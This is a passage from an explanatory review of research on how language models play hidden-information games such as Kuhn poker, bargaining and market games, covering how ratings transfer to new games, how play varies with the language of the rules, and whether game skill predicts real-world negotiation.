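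The researchers also had a model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves, scoring it from 0 to 3 on each of three skills: using the player's own cards, planning, and thinking about the opponent. For each skill, they compared the third of games that depended on it most with the third that depended on it least. An extra point for using one's own cards was associated with 0.59 more chips in the games that needed it, and an extra point for planning was associated with 0.69 more. For thinking about the opponent, the difference was only 0.08, with a standard error of 0.21. These are correlations, and a model may write more about its cards when they are about to decide the deal.

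The tournament had little chance of rewarding a model for studying its opponent, so the results do not establish that thinking about the opponent is useless. A model sees only a few of its opponent's moves before the deal ends, and it starts the next deal with no memory of them. In the simulations used to measure difficulty, knowing which of the simple programs it was facing gave a player almost no advantage in any of the 50 games. A match of 100 deals in which the model remembers earlier deals would be a much better test.

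### From card games to markets and maps

To test whether the ratings predict results in other games, Shadarevian and colleagues had the generator make ten new games and predicted the rankings before any model played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Since the games came from the same generator, this mostly shows that the ratings are reliable. In ten card games with no betting, the correlation was 0.83.

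They then built six games of other kinds, and ten models played all of them:

| New game | What players do | Correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | pursue secret goals, steal, peek and accuse | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | decide when to end the game with a claim the opponent may challenge | 0.84 |
| Bargaining | negotiate a contract with private values | 0.82 |
| Board game | fight under fog of war with secret goals | 0.79 |
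| Market | sell competing products over many rounds | 0.78 |
| Market Salad | draft cards, some of which are harmful | 0.66 |
| All six combined | | 0.95 |

The single-game correlations mainly show that frontier models beat weaker ones. The ten models consist of five frontier models and five much weaker ones, so a game that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The combined figure is better evidence that the ranking within each group carries over too. Individual models can still depart from the overall ranking in particular games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

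The ranking may only show which models are better at everything. To test this, the researchers used LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the combined results of the six games. When they held LMArena scores constant, the original ratings still predicted the new results, with a correlation of 0.90. The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are only ten models. LMArena also puts the same five models on top, so the comparison depends entirely on the order within the top five and the bottom five. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, so scores on mathematics or programming tests would be a more demanding control, because a model that reasons well in general might do well on both those tests and the games.

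Some evidence suggests that the models don't depend on what they remember about poker. The frontier models' lead was somewhat larger in games less like Kuhn and Leduc poker, and this trend disappeared after adjustment for the five measures of difficulty. If the models depended on memory, the lead should be largest in the games most like those two.

A model can also write a program that plays unfamiliar games. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite a search method that works from a game's rules and samples the hidden state. The resulting methods ranked near the top against 15 established ones in tests on more than 400 games, including some they weren't developed on. This shows that models can design a general method, but it doesn't show that they play well themselves.

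### The same game in another language

A skill that carries over to new games should also persist when a game's rules are translated into another language. *Skill Issue* tests this by having a model play against itself and giving each side the rules in a different language. Native speakers checked the translations into eight languages, and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters played 518,400 games.

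English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. The researchers scored each language in each game by its share of wins minus its share of losses. The gap between the best and worst languages averaged 1.07 out of a possible 2 in Colonel Blotto, but only 0.13 in Kuhn poker.

The models' play in Kuhn poker varied much more across languages than their results did. Qwen3-4B bet the Jack 22.5% of the time in Spanish and 47.4% in Arabic. No equilibrium strategy bets it more than a third of the time. Gemma 4 E4B hardly ever bluffed in any language. Such errors may not affect the results if the opponent doesn't adapt. Folding the King is a plain mistake because it can't lose, but Ministral 3 3B folded it in 10.4% of cases in French and 23.7% in Hebrew.

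Memory is a problem here too, because a model may recall a solution in one language but fail to use it in another. In Nim, players take objects from piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning first move is to take two from the pile of three. Qwen3-4B found this move 80.8% of the time in English, 24.6% in French and 4.0% in Hebrew. It mentioned the winning strategy about as often in French as in English, but in French it usually failed to carry it out.

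When Gemma played tic-tac-toe with German instructions, asking it to reason in English closed 89% of the gap with its all-English play. Larger models may be more consistent, but *Skill Issue* didn't test any.

Language also affects bargaining and cooperation games, which are closer to everyday dealings. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) held the rules, incentives and models constant over 4,320 negotiation games. In one of its three settings, models traded more in every Indian language tested than in English, although the payoffs stayed balanced. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the prompt's language changed which strategies models preferred in repeated cooperation games.

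### Do game scores predict real deals?

The bargaining game from Shadarevian and colleagues provides the closest to direct evidence of a link, because the same models played it and the card games. Two players negotiate four parts of a contract, each with private values. Models with higher card-game ratings earned more for themselves, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation with the total value the two sides created was only 0.54. Strength in zero-sum games therefore predicts how much a model gets from a deal better than it predicts how good the deal is for both sides combined. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away. The bargaining game is still a simulation, though, with a rulebook and a fixed list of terms.

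*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates supply contract negotiations in which both sides have private information. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and secured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational agents. After subtracting the cost of delay, the models secured only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational agents. The agreement rate doesn't reflect most of this loss. The study doesn't test whether scores in other games predict how well models bargain.

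*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) compared older models' results in a buying and selling game with their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Models with higher test scores generally negotiated better, though there were many exceptions. General ability could therefore explain part of any link between game scores and negotiating skill.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers of real goods in a classified-ads market for staff at the company's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. The stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out. This is evidence that differences between models matter in real transactions,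 but the project covered one office and one company's models, and it didn't compare the models' prices with their results in games.

Nobody seems to have shown that a model's score in games with hidden information predicts how it will do in a real negotiation or purchase. Testing this would require a dozen or so models with both game ratings and results from deals with real money, and a check of whether the game ratings predict those results better than an ordinary reasoning test does.
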